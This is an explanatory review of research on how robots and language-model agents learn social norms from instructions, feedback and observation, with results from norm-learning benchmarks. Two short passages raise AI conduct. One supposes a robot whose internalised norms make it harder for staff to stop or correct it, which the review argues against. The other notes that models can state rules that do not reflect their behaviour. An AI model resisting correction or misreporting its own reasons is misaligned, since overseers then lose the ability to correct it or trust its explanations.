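The format did show when an agent had no evidence. The first agent had no data on using computers in the boardroom, so its interval stayed at [0, 1]. But the method needs much more computation as norms accumulate, because it treats each combination of true and false norms as a separate hypothesis. Six actions give 64 combinations, and the 14 actions in the human experiment give 16,384. Considering one context and one deontic type at a time limits the number of combinations, but it also prevents the agent from noticing how a prohibition affects a duty.

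Sarathy and colleagues make a more doubtful assumption about evidence. They would let an agent that sees someone being quiet in a library treat this as that person's endorsement of the norm that quiet is obligatory. Inferring norms from behavior in this way is reasonable for permissions, since people seldom do forbidden things in full view. For obligations, it treats the fact that a behavior is common as evidence that it is required. An agent that used it at a beach would soon record eating ice cream as obligatory.

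### What each kind of store can express

Engineers can also store norms as formulas in temporal logic, as frames with named slots like those in Olson and Forbus's system, or as a *reward function*, which gives a number for each action in each situation. Agents built on language models can keep norms as ordinary sentences, and any neural network can store learned behaviour in its *weights*, the numerical settings that training adjusts.

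| Store | Deontic type | Prevalence and demand | To change one norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function | only as gains and penalties | at most demand, mixed with everything else of value | recalculate the rewards |
| Weighted temporal logic | duties and bans, with permission as the absence of either | demand as a weight, no prevalence | replace a formula |
| Frame | a slot | a slot for each, if the designer adds them | edit the slot |
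| Sentence | any type, with exceptions and reasons | both, if the writer gives them | edit the text |
| Network weights | no separate entry | no separate entries | train again |

The differences are clearer when norms conflict. The library robot should keep quiet, but it should also warn a reader whose headphones are drowning out the fire alarm. A reward function might assign −6 to the noise and +40 to the warning. The robot would add these to get 34, and shout. Shouting is the right action, but the total does not record that the robot broke one norm to keep another. An action that broke no norm could also score 34. The robot therefore could not explain to the other readers why it shouted.

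Temporal logic keeps the two norms separate. Kasenberg and Scheutz's (2018) method, as Malle and colleagues describe it, picks the action with the lowest total penalty, based on how strong each violated norm is and how long the violation lasts. Suppose the penalty is 6 points per second for making noise and 40 points per second for leaving somebody in danger. The robot can shout for one second, or walk over silently in four seconds and tap on the desk. The penalty is 6 for shouting and 160 for walking, so the robot shouts. If the library is only about to close, and the penalty for leaving the reader uninformed is 1 point per second, the penalty for walking is 4 and the robot walks. In either case, it can afterwards name the norm it broke and the one it kept.

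The formula for quiet might still contain an "if", as in "always, if the robot is in the library, it is quiet". This does no harm, because when the "if" part is false, the robot is elsewhere and is not violating the norm. The weakness of the method is that penalties add up. With these numbers, 30 seconds of noise gets a penalty of 180, which is more than the penalty for leaving somebody in danger for four seconds. A designer who thinks that no amount of noise matters as much as a life would have to rank the norms instead of weighting them. The result also depends heavily on the weights, which somebody has to choose or estimate.

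Systems that store norms as separate records often use priority rules. Olson lists three common ones, which favor the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. How well they work depends on how the norms overlap. "Do not cook" and "you may cook" conflict directly, and the later statement presumably reflects a change of mind. The more specific norm "children may talk in the library during story hour" is a sensible exception to "keep quiet in the library". But "do not cook in the kitchen" and "you should help" conflict only when someone needs help with cooking there, and neither is a special case of the other. The fire alarm is a conflict of this kind. Specificity does not settle it, and recency can give the wrong answer, because the robot should warn the reader even if the librarian asked for quiet a minute ago.

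Olson's own system infers one person's current wishes from what they have said over time, and recency is a much better guide in that case. The system uses defeasible reasoning to derive the preferences for specific norms and for recent ones, so nobody has to edit the stored norms as new ones arrive.

Frames have difficulty with exceptions. In one of Olson's examples, a woman named Karli forbids cooking peppers with a plastic spatula and later says she doesn't mind it when her son is asleep. Olson adds the son's sleep to the context slot and presents the result as a permission. But the evaluation slot still contains "impermissible", and the context slot specifies when a norm is active, so the frame literally forbids the spatula exactly when Karli allows it. The agent needs either a frame whose context slot says the son is awake, or a second frame with a link that marks it as an exception to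 the first.

Sentences can express such an exception easily. They can also include the reason for a rule, which may help a language model choose which of two conflicting norms should give way. However, the choice depends on the wording of the two norms and on whether both are in the model's context, and there is no calculation to inspect, as there is with weighted violations. If the norms exist only in the network's weights, the network cannot look up either of them, and an observer has to infer from many of its choices which norm usually takes priority.

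### Explicit norms or learned patterns?

People may not store a separate record for each norm. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that people mostly act by *predictive pattern completion*. They model a person as an actor with something like a language model in the brain. The actor takes in the situation, recalls relevant memories, and predicts what someone like them would do in it. The actor then does what they predicted and stores the whole episode in memory.

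They imagine a woman called Alice, who is hungry and sees an apple and a banana. If she recalls that she likes apples, she probably eats the apple. If she also recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden should have a stronger effect than Bob's request, and she would recall it in many more situations. But she needs no memory that plates are inedible, because the network has already learned that.

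Leibo and co-authors distinguish *explicit* norms, which people can state precisely, such as laws, from *implicit* norms, which guide behaviour but are hard to put into words, such as how far to stand from someone in conversation. In their model, explicit norms are stored as text in memory and implicit norms are stored in the weights. With enough repetition, an explicit norm becomes implicit, and the person no longer needs to recall it.

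The theory therefore still includes explicit rules, though it holds that implicit norms guide most human social behaviour. People can still change what they do by attending to a rule. Leibo and co-authors also say that remembered examples remain valuable for rare exceptions and for patterns that depend heavily on context. The first fact they set out to explain is how much norms depend on context, so explicit memory may be more important than their emphasis on habit suggests.

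They also agree with Malle and colleagues that a reward function is the wrong place for norms. In their account, a scolding works by informing both the offender and bystanders about what is appropriate. They mainly oppose theories in which people maximise some quantity, because small changes in the numbers can alter the results dramatically and modellers have little basis for choosing them. The same objection applies to the weights in Kasenberg and Scheutz's method, and to any graded demand that a designer sets by hand.

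Leibo and co-authors argue that people rely mostly on implicit norms, because people follow familiar norms quickly, even when distracted, and often can't say why something is wrong. The speed is weak evidence about how norms are stored, because a well-organised set of records can also be quick to search. The difficulty of giving reasons is better evidence, because people who looked up a rule about conversational distance should be able to report it. This distance also varies with how well people know each other, how loud the room is and which country they are in, and frames written by an engineer to cover all this would probably work less well than a network trained on many conversations.

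A norm such as clearing trays is different because people can state it and a community can abolish it in an afternoon. If a network had learned the old rule, a reminder in memory could override the habit, much as Alice might eat a plate if she remembered that this particular plate was edible. But the reminder works only if the agent recalls it at the right moment. Leibo and co-authors' model retrieves the memory that most resembles the current situation, and the note "staff now collect crockery" may not closely resemble the sight of a tray.

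The theory also starts from an adult who already knows a culture, and Leibo and co-authors acknowledge that it explains less about how people reach that point. This matters for an agent that enters a community whose customs were not in its training data. At first the agent would have to rely on its memory, where it could store episodes instead of rules. It might store three diners carrying away their trays and another getting a disapproving look for leaving his, and let the network extend the pattern. Episodes keep details that the agent may need if its first interpretation is wrong, but it would have to generalise from them again whenever somebody asked what the rule was.

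A language model can state a rule when asked, even if the norm is stored only in its weights, but the rule may sound plausible and have little to do with the model's behaviour. In that case, the model would not meet the demand that an agent be able to express what it has learned. Leibo and co-authors regard people's explanations of their own conduct as further pattern completion. They cite patients with a severed connection between the halves of the brain, who confidently invent reasons for actions that the speaking half did not start. An engineer can check a model's stated rule by changing the situation. If a robot says that it is quiet because people are reading, it should speak normally after the last reader has left, unless it has some other reason to stay quiet.

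## How can one learner combine the routes?

In its first week at a hospital, a delivery robot might hear a nurse say "Knock before you go in", see a surgeon enter a patient's room without knocking, and get a frown from a patient as it rolls through the door. All three events may concern the same norm. If the robot keeps one record per norm, whatever its format, each event must be able to change that record.

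The nurse's command specifies the action and shows that somebody requires it, but leaves out any exceptions. The surgeon may have been acting on one of those exceptions, or may just have been rude. The frown shows that something bothered the patient, which could be the missing knock or a squeaking wheel. So the robot has to work out what each event implies about the norm and how far to rely on it. If it treated the nurse's command and the surgeon's action as equally strong evidence for and against the norm, the two would cancel out.

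The events also affect different parts of the record. In *Norm learning, teaching, and change*, Malle and Chi (2024) identify six properties in a person's representation of a norm and ask which of them change. The surgeon's behavior should lower the robot's estimate of how many people knock, but should have much less effect on its estimate of how strongly the staff demand knocking.

### How people teach when they can choose

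Engineers have to deal with much of this because people don't teach by a single method. Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle had people teach a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. The teachers could instruct the robot or evaluate the actions it proposed, and 89.5% of them did both, according to *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023). They adapted their choice to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and the progress it seemed to be making. Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues report in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* that most participants in Chi and Malle's initial studies had also combined the two methods. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023), Chi and Malle report that people's growing trust in the robot also affected their choice.

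A robot that accepts only one kind of input would therefore miss part of what most teachers offer. The studies also show that teachers choose a method partly in response to the learner. If a nurse switches from instructing the robot to evaluating it, she may have changed her mind about the robot while the norm stayed the same. The teachers could only instruct or evaluate, so the 89.5% figure does not measure how often people would have demonstrated the action or just frowned.

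Outside an experiment, where people don't have separate buttons for instructions and evaluations, a single remark can be both, such as "No, the other door." Tarakli's (2026) thesis on teachable robots in education proposes a framework, ECLAIR, for interpreting the varied spoken feedback that children give a robot. A robot learning norms would also have to decide whether the remark about the door expressed a general rule or concerned only that door.

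A lack of correction is also hard to interpret. Methods that learn from corrections have assumed that people correct a robot only when it departs significantly from what they want, and that people can judge accurately when a correction is needed. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) examined these assumptions with 60 people supervising a robot that picked up and placed objects. If people correct a clumsy robot less readily than a skilled one, for example, an uncorrected action is weaker evidence of approval when the robot is clumsy.

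### A robot that learns who owns what

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) presents a system that learns property norms from both stated rules and single cases. In the paper's hypothetical example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and hears "Don't, that's Casey's!" From this remark, the robot can learn that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick the mug up, and that Casey's ownership is the reason.

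The robot separately stores a probability for each possible owner of each object, a database of what it may and may not do with particular objects, and a set of general rules. For example, the rule "forbid trash if ownedBy any" bans throwing away anything that belongs to anyone the robot knows of. The robot assumes that it may do whatever no rule forbids.

1. When a person forbids an action on one object, the robot starts from a rule that would forbid the action on everything. It adds conditions, such as a colour or an owner, until the rule still covers this object but covers as few permitted ones as possible.
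2. When a person allows something that a rule forbids, the robot looks for an exception that covers this object and few forbidden ones, and subtracts it from the rule.
3. When a person states a prohibition, the robot compares it with the cases it already knows and adds conditions where they conflict. Somebody who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while they are using it.
4. When a person states a general permission, the robot narrows it so that it lifts as few known bans as possible, then subtracts it from the existing rules.

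The robot may therefore interpret an instruction more narrowly than it was stated, but never more broadly. Tan and colleagues justify this by the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. Speakers leave out details that the context supplies, but someone who wanted the robot to leave everyone's things alone would not say "my stuff".

This works well when a speaker has been careless, but badly when she is announcing a change. Suppose Casey let the robot move three of her red mugs last month, and today tells it to leave her things alone. The old permissions are still in the database, so the robot might conclude that she meant everything except the red things. If no added condition removed enough of the conflict between her rule and the old permissions, the robot would not adopt the rule at all.

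A ban can also change what the robot believes about the facts. Suppose the robot knows only one rule against throwing things away, and it protects owned objects. Suppose also that Casey is the only possible owner, and the robot gives a probability of 0.3 that a certain bag is hers. If someone tells the robot not to throw the bag away, Bayes' rule raises this probability to 1, because nothing else the robot knows would explain the ban. But if the bag were red and the robot also knew a rule protecting red objects, it would have expected the ban anyway, and the probability would stay at 0.3.

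The ban might instead come from a norm the robot hasn't learned yet. Tan and colleagues wanted to calculate the probabilities of rules and owners together, but had no principled way to choose starting probabilities for the rules, so they used a threshold. If the rules contradict at most 10% of what people have told the robot about particular objects, the robot keeps the rules and revises its beliefs about owners. Above 10%, it looks for new rules. After seeing the surgeon, the hospital robot could similarly change its mind about the norm or decide that the room must have been empty.

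The researchers tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people, each of whom owned five. The robot had to work out three norms from permissions and bans for individual blocks. The norms prohibited throwing away owned blocks, picking up one particular person's blocks, and collecting red blocks. The table gives the accuracy of the rules the robot learned. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%.

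| Share of permissions and bans provided | Owners known | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

With little or uncertain information, the learned rules often differed considerably in meaning from the true ones. Tan and colleagues expect that a person could then correct the robot by stating the right rule. That is plausible, but in these tests the robot learned only from examples. In a video, a real robot called Baxter hears "No Baxter, that's mine!" as it clears away a red object, and then leaves the speaker's other red objects alone. The video shows that one system can use both examples and stated rules, but it doesn't measure how much the stated rules help.

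In another simulated test, the robot had to throw away every block that no norm protected, and a simulated teacher corrected each mistake. The robot made 6.3 mistakes on average, while one that assumed everything was permitted would have made 15. When the teacher did not correct it, the robot recorded its own prediction as a confirmed example. This was safe because the simulated teacher caught every mistake, which a busy nurse could not be expected to do.

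The rules apply only to the robot's own actions, so it cannot recognise when one person wrongly takes another's mug. It also does not learn from how people treat each other's property, and it has no entry for demand. When it rates throwing away a wallet as forbidden to degree 0.75, the number reflects its doubt about whether somebody owns the wallet, not how upset the owner would be.

### One reward function for instructions and scores

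Another way to combine routes is to ask people for norms and then correct them through feedback. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, proposed surveying a community about the norms for each setting and giving the answers to an agent as a starting set. The agent would then play a "Norm Learning Game", in which it proposes actions for a given situation and people comment on them.

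Their survey data suggest why the game would be needed. When 80 people typed the norms for everyday scenes, they listed on average 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions per scene. In another study, 100 people were generally slower to recognise prohibitions than prescriptions. So people may well forget to mention a prohibition in a survey even though they would object at once if a robot broke it.

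The group then worked on an algorithm that learns from both kinds of teaching Chi and Malle had observed. Eric Rosen and his co-authors present it in *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), and Hsiung and colleagues give the equations in a companion report. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 50 squares in five colours. It has to reach a goal and stay out of prohibited rooms, and each square's colour shows what kind of square it is. For each colour, the robot stores one number, its estimate of the reward for entering a square of that colour.

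1. From these numbers the robot calculates how good each action *a* would be in each situation *s*, and turns the results into a policy π(*a* | *s*) that makes better actions more likely.
2. After the robot acts, the teacher either names the action it should have taken or gives a score *f* to the action it did take.
3. If the teacher names an action *a′*, the robot adjusts its numbers to reduce −log π(*a′* | *s*), which makes that action more likely.
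4. If the teacher gives a score, the robot adjusts its numbers to reduce −*f* log π(*a* | *s*). A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative score makes it less likely.

When the score is 1, the two formulas are the same, so praising an action has the same effect on the policy as commanding it. A score of 2 doubles the effect. This puts commands and praise on a common but arbitrary scale. If one nurse gives scores up to 2 and another up to 10, the second will have five times the influence for no good reason.

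The teacher and the learner also have to agree on what a score refers to. In Hsiung and colleagues' tests, where all the teachers were programs, one teacher scored actions by their long-term consequences, given how the robot was currently behaving. With this teacher, robots that gave weight to distant rewards reached the goal but entered many prohibited rooms, while robots that focused on immediate rewards kept out of those rooms but hardly ever reached the goal. The researchers explain that the teacher was scoring long-term consequences while the robot applied each score to its latest step. A teacher that judged only the latest step, and assumed perfect behaviour from then on, did much better with the first group of robots.

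When the researchers randomly mixed this second kind of score with instructions, the robots usually reached the goal and committed very few violations. More instruction tended to reduce violations, and more scoring tended to help the robots reach the goal. The researchers judged 70% instruction and 30% scoring the best compromise, though the proportions made only a modest difference. Rosen and his co-authors found that robots learned faster when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of commenting on each step.

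Because the method stores everything as reward, a low number for a colour could mean that people forbid entry or that a teacher dislikes the room. Malle and colleagues had warned of this confusion in 2020. If the teacher left, the robot could not tell which of its numbers it should still follow.

### Agents that keep their norms as text

Language models make it easier to put different kinds of evidence into one format, because they can describe almost anything in words. In *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to run ten agents for two simulated days around a café. Three agents, the "norm entrepreneurs", began with norms to spread, such as "no smoking indoors". The other seven began with none, and some liked to smoke in public or talk loudly.

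Each agent keeps its norms in a database. Each record contains the norm as a sentence, its importance from 1 to 100, and a label, which is "descriptive" for what people usually do or "injunctive" for what they ought to do. The record also shows whether the norm is active and whether it is valid.

1. After a conversation, the language model looks for a norm in what the speakers said. It does the same with the thoughts it has generated about what the agent has observed. In both cases it writes a new record with the switches off.
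2. It checks that the norm matches the conversation or thought it came from, that the agent does not already have it, that the label is right, and that it does not conflict with a norm the agent already accepts.
3. If the record passes all four checks, the model turns the switches on. From then on it takes the norm into account when it plans the agent's day and again when it chooses each action.
4. When the importance scores in the database add up to more than a set limit, the model merges related norms into more general ones and switches off the originals.

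In all five runs, every agent had adopted and was following the norms against smoking indoors and being loud in public by the end of the second day. A norm of tipping after meals spread more slowly. At 9:00, another agent told a smoker called Carlos that smoking indoors is harmful, and he apologised and put out his cigarette. Twelve minutes later he was smoking in the café again, and one of the norm entrepreneurs told him it was strictly prohibited. By 9:17 the norm was in his database, and the next day he reminded someone else of it.

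But the checks discard a lot of evidence. Once Carlos has the norm, further reminders count as duplicates, so his record would look the same whether two people had told him or twenty. The check for conflicts favours whichever norm the agent learned first. If the café opened a smoking room, an agent who already accepted "no smoking indoors" would probably reject the news. And because a norm is labelled either descriptive or injunctive, one record cannot show both how many people comply and how strongly they demand it.

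The model extracted norms better from conversations than from observation, according to thirty people who each watched a replay of one agent's two days. On a seven-point scale, they rated its output 5.77 for conversations and 5.13 for observation, where it sometimes repeated a thought instead of extracting a norm from it. They also noticed that it rated almost every norm between 80 and 100 for importance, so those scores did little to separate serious norms from minor ones.

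Both models had also already been trained on a great deal of text about smoking indoors, so the results are better evidence that a shared rule can spread through such a store than that agents can learn a rule that is new to them. Ren and colleagues leave sanctions to later work, apart from the reminders that agents give each other.

### Older designs for agents with norms

Researchers were combining these routes in simulations before conversational language models existed. Rosaria Conte, Giulia Andrighetto and Marco Campennì designed the EMIL architecture to recognise norms from both messages and behaviour. The two can support each other, since a remark like "one has to queue here" suggests a rule, and seeing people queue makes that rule more credible.

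Other designs could store norms but not acquire them. The BOID architecture, named after its beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, stores what society wants separately from what the agent wants. An agent that wants a cigarette after dinner can therefore notice that the restaurant forbids smoking, and decide whether to follow the rule or its desire. But the agent cannot generate its own obligations, so the designer has to enter them.

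Such an agent would also have to recognise social roles to learn obligations from sanctions, because an observer who does not know what a traffic warden is cannot tell a parking fine from a robbery.

Research on socialisation raises the question of whether obligations should stay separate from desires. In Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, people may at first follow a rule only because of rewards and punishments, and then out of pride or shame. Later they may accept the value behind it, and eventually it may become part of their identity. By this standard, a BOID agent has not fully internalised its norms, because they never become its own goals. A more faithful model of people would move some norms from obligations to desires as the agent developed.

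This seems a poor idea for an artificial agent, because a hospital robot that had come to value knocking for its own sake would be harder to stop when the staff no longer wanted it to knock.

### Treating every signal as a choice

The most general recipe for combining signals comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020). As Hsiung and colleagues describe it, a person can teach in many ways, and whatever they choose to do is evidence about the reward they have in mind. The recipe assumes that people are *Boltzmann rational*, which means that they choose as Oldenburg and Tan's orchard learner expected other agents to, with better options likelier but not certain. Let *c* be the signal a person gives, *r* a possible reward function, and *V*(*c*, *r*) how good the behaviour that the signal calls for would be if *r* were correct. A Boltzmann-rational person then gives the signal with probability

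P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β *V*(*c*, *r*)) / Σ exp(β *V*(*c′*, *r*))

The sum covers every signal the person could have given. β measures how reliably people choose the best signal, and at β = 0 they choose at random. The learner uses this probability in Bayes' rule to update its belief in each reward function.

Suppose the hospital robot is unsure whether knocking is worth two points more than walking straight in or makes no difference. A nurse can tell it to knock or to go in. With β = 1, she would tell it to knock with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so her command to knock multiplies the odds that knocking matters by 1.76. A patient can frown or not. Because frowns are harder to interpret, the robot might use β = 0.5 for them, and a frown then multiplies the odds by 1.46. Starting from even odds, the two signals together raise the probability that knocking matters to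 0.72.

The recipe deals with both difficulties from the start of this section, because *V* puts signals of different forms on a common scale and β adjusts for their reliability. But Hsiung and colleagues object that teachers differ in personality, style and goals, and may not choose in a Boltzmann-rational way. The recipe also treats the choice of teaching method as evidence about the reward. In Chi and Malle's study, teachers chose their method partly by how well the robot was doing, so a robot that ignored this would mistake some comments on its progress for information about the task.

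Norms pose a more basic problem, because a reward function describes what somebody wants. A nurse may find knocking tiresome and still tell the robot to knock because the hospital requires it. The formula would still work if we treated this as something she wants. But if she also told the robot to dim the lights because she had a headache, it would store both instructions in the same way. It could not tell that other nurses would insist on knocking and had never heard of the instruction to dim the lights.

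Instead of reward functions, the robot could use the same mathematics to compare hypotheses about which norms exist, how strongly the staff demand them, how many people comply and what each person wants for themselves. It would then treat commands and frowns as depending mainly on how strongly the staff demand a norm, and people's conduct as depending on both the norm and their own wishes. Oldenburg and Tan's learner already does part of this for conduct.

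In an example with invented numbers, the surgeon's behavior no longer cancels out the nurse's instruction. Suppose that 80% of staff knock if the hospital demands it and 50% knock if it doesn't. Seeing the surgeon walk straight in multiplies the robot's odds that there is a demand by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Suppose also that the probability of a nurse telling a new robot that it must knock is 0.3 if there is a demand and 0.01 if there isn't, so being told multiplies the odds by 30. If a patient is twice as likely to frown when there is a demand, the three factors multiply to 24, and a robot that started at even odds is now 96% sure. Seeing the surgeon would still slightly lower the robot's estimate of how many people knock.

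Someone has to supply all these probabilities, including how often people say nothing about a violation. As with Dempster's rule, repetition would count as new evidence, so the robot would be too confident if the nurse had spoken up only because she saw the patient frown.

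## Can present language-model agents learn an unfamiliar norm from other agents?

A hospital robot that runs on a language model might knock on patients' doors from its first day only because the model was trained on text about hospitals. To test whether the robot can learn from the staff, researchers need norms that cannot have been in the training text.

Most tests of norms in AI use familiar ones. As *NormGym* describes them, Social Chemistry has models reason about rules of thumb that people wrote for everyday situations, and NormBank organises norms by social and cultural setting. EgoNormia tests norms with video filmed from a person's point of view, and the unstated norms in *NormAct* are also familiar. Models can do very well on familiar norms. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, six models estimated American norms in 555 everyday scenarios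 and were clearly more accurate than the average of the 320 people who did the same.

Such knowledge would be useful to a robot in a typical American hospital, but it would not help on a ward where staff tie a ribbon to the door handle when a patient is asleep, unless the robot could work out what the ribbon meant from the staff's behaviour. Two studies from 2026 test this ability with silly rules, which are enforced but pointless. Köster and colleagues used the same kind of rule with reinforcement learners.

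### A café with a hidden rule

*NormGym* places a newcomer on a grid that represents a café, along with several other agents in orange, green or blue shirts. Every agent has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving by a door. A hidden norm applies to all the agents. The researchers wrote 50 norms in four families.

| Family | Number of norms | What the norms restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
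| Access | 12 | where agents may go | everyone must leave by the bottom door |
| Procedure | 11 | how or when an agent may move | agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | how agents queue | the queue goes one step left, then straight back from the counter |
| Allocation | 11 | who may use what | orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

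An agent is physically able to break the norm, but when it does, a red cross visible to everyone appears beside it for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points for each violation and earns 10 for each goal, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

The newcomer learns for 200 steps. At each step, the model receives a picture of the café and a text description, picks a move, and writes down its current guess about the norm. It is told that the group follows a norm and that it should find out which. A program controls the other agents and makes nearly all of them obey the norm, but the group always includes one agent that ignores it so that the newcomer can observe some violations.

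The researchers then freeze the newcomer's last guess and test it in three new episodes in the café and three in another setting, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it reaches both goals without any violations, which the paper calls *joint success*. The table gives the percentage of tests that ended in joint success. The four family columns cover the café tests.

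| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human attempt per norm | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

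Four smaller models with openly available weights scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

The strongest models learn unfamiliar norms some of the time, and what they learn mostly carries over to a new setting. They fail mainly because they don't find the norm. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so it had little trouble getting around the café. Sol's joint success rose by nearly 47 points when the researchers told it the rule, so a one-sentence explanation helped it far more than 200 steps of watching and trying. Sol still failed about one test in ten after being told, so a small part of the problem is applying a known rule.

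The human success rate of 88% counts only the best attempt at each norm. Fifty people each tried two of 25 randomly selected norms, so each norm got about four attempts. This shows that people can solve the tasks, which was the researchers' aim. But if every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 41% would be enough for the best of four to succeed 88% of the time. The published figure therefore doesn't show whether the average person did better or worse than Opus 5.

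The researchers also trained ordinary reinforcement learners from scratch, one for each norm, for a million steps. With penalties for violations and collisions, these learners reached joint success in only 8.0% or 12.7% of café tests, depending on the type of network. Their task scores were 10.7% and 16.0%, while similar learners trained without the penalties scored close to 100%. The penalised learners waited on about 55% of steps, and in roughly a fifth of the tests they did nothing but wait. They seem to have learned to avoid moving in general rather than to avoid the one door that was off limits.

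### Which evidence changes a model's mind

To see what the language models learned from, the researchers had a judge score how well each written guess matched the true norm, from 1 to 7, and then looked at what had happened just before the guesses improved. The guesses improved most after the newcomer broke the norm itself, less after it saw another agent break the norm, and hardly at all after it saw agents comply. Most people who played the same game said they had relied either on watching others or about equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

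At step 40, Sol wrongly believed that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another colour group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none of them received a red cross. Every violation in this café brings a cross, so one such move was enough to disprove the belief, but Sol kept it until it received a penalty itself at step 96.

But the experiment's design may exaggerate how much more a model learns from its own violations than from other agents'. According to the prompts in the appendix, the newcomer's memory covers the last ten steps, plus up to five earlier steps in which it was penalised itself. The memory marks only the newcomer's own penalties. Another agent's red cross appears in the picture for one step and is then lost unless the newcomer mentioned it in its reasoning. A person with the same record would probably also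 learn more from their own mistakes. This doesn't fully explain why the models ignored compliance, because the memory did list where everyone had been, and ten steps would have covered about 30 of the 173 moves.

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then levelled off, although the models kept breaking the norm and getting penalties. So more time in the café would probably not have helped them much. The weaker models often broke the norm and learned little from doing so.

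These results depend on the judge, which was Sol itself. When 30 people reviewed 300 of its scores, they agreed with 70% and disagreed with 14%. They saw the judge's score and reasons before giving their own view, which may have made them more likely to agree. The scores are probably reliable enough to show a large difference between kinds of evidence, but small differences would mean little.

### Training a model on other norms

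An obvious remedy is to train a model on many norms and hope that it gets better at finding new ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model that reads text and pictures, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family. For example, a model trained on some queue shapes then had to discover a different one.

The study compared four exercises. In one, the model read a record of past events and picked the norm from a list. In another, it chose a permitted and efficient move. In a third, it judged whether another agent's move would break the norm. The fourth combined choosing moves with judging them.

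| Training | Accuracy on the exercise itself, before and after | Joint success with new norms |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.0% |
| Picking the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a move | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging others' moves | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choosing and judging | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned the exercises and could do them with norms it had not met in training. It made much less progress in the café, where it had to gather the evidence itself and then act on it. Its best joint success rate there was 13.7% (7 of 51 tests), from one round of training. Better navigation can't explain this result, because the model that had practised only choosing moves completed nearly as many goals (43.1% against 44.1%) but had a joint success rate of only 2.0%. Judging others' moves therefore seems to have helped once the model had also practised choosing moves.

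Even after training, the model's guesses about the norm hardly changed when it watched other agents. The training may have made it quicker to recognise the kind of rule it had practised, without teaching it to test a guess against what the others do. The researchers trained only one small model, and a larger one might respond differently.

### A debate that shuts newcomers out

In the café, a red cross shows everyone which move was wrong. People are usually less helpful, and may just stop talking to a newcomer who offends them. Wynn and colleagues built a community of agents that works this way. Two agents running on GPT-5 Nano discuss difficult multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro test, and a newcomer running on a weaker model, Gemma 3 4B, can improve its answers by reading theirs. If the newcomer's last message broke the community's norm, it receives only "No response" from them.

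The 48 norms concern how agents write. Some require a symbol, a greeting or exactly three paragraphs. Others require an invented word, such as "plok" in place of "therefore". The newcomer works through 50 questions, with three rounds of discussion for each. It only watches at first, then gradually takes part more.

In the simplest version, the newcomer's only help was a record of the last ten debates in its prompt. It almost never followed the norm, even when it ran on a Claude Sonnet model, and fewer than 30% of its answers were correct. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough and that an agent needs a *normative module*, a separate component that works out the norm and edits the newcomer's messages to fit it. They tried four designs for this module.

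- Direct Edit rewrites the message so that it resembles the community's past conversations, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit the description.
- The Contrastive module compares the community's messages with the newcomer's rejected ones and looks for the smallest rule that separates them.
- The Theory of Mind module also estimates what each member of the community believes the norm to be, and whether that member is enforcing it.

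All four can run on a stronger model than the newcomer does. Adding a module made the newcomer follow the norm far more often, but this comparison changes more than the architecture. The prompt for the memory-only version never mentions a norm. It tells the newcomer to find constructive ways to restart the conversation if the others are unwilling to engage, so a model following it might reasonably respond to silence by being friendlier. But the Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules are given instructions to look for a hidden rule, and even hints that it may involve a required word or symbol. Part of the improvement may come from telling a model that there is a norm to find. The researchers could have tested this by adding the same instructions to the memory-only prompt.

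Performance depended heavily on the module's model. On average, the newcomer followed the norm 69% of the time when modules ran on Gemma 4 31B, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and about 35% for GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the most reliable design, at 61%. Infer + Edit reached 63% with Gemma 4 but only 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3, probably because a bad description makes every edit based on it worse.

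More elaborate reasoning about other agents' minds did not clearly help. In a smaller test with six norms and Qwen3, a newcomer using the Theory of Mind module followed the norm 20.0% of the time. When it also estimated what the others thought about it, the rate rose to 21.1%, but this increase was far smaller than the variation between norms.

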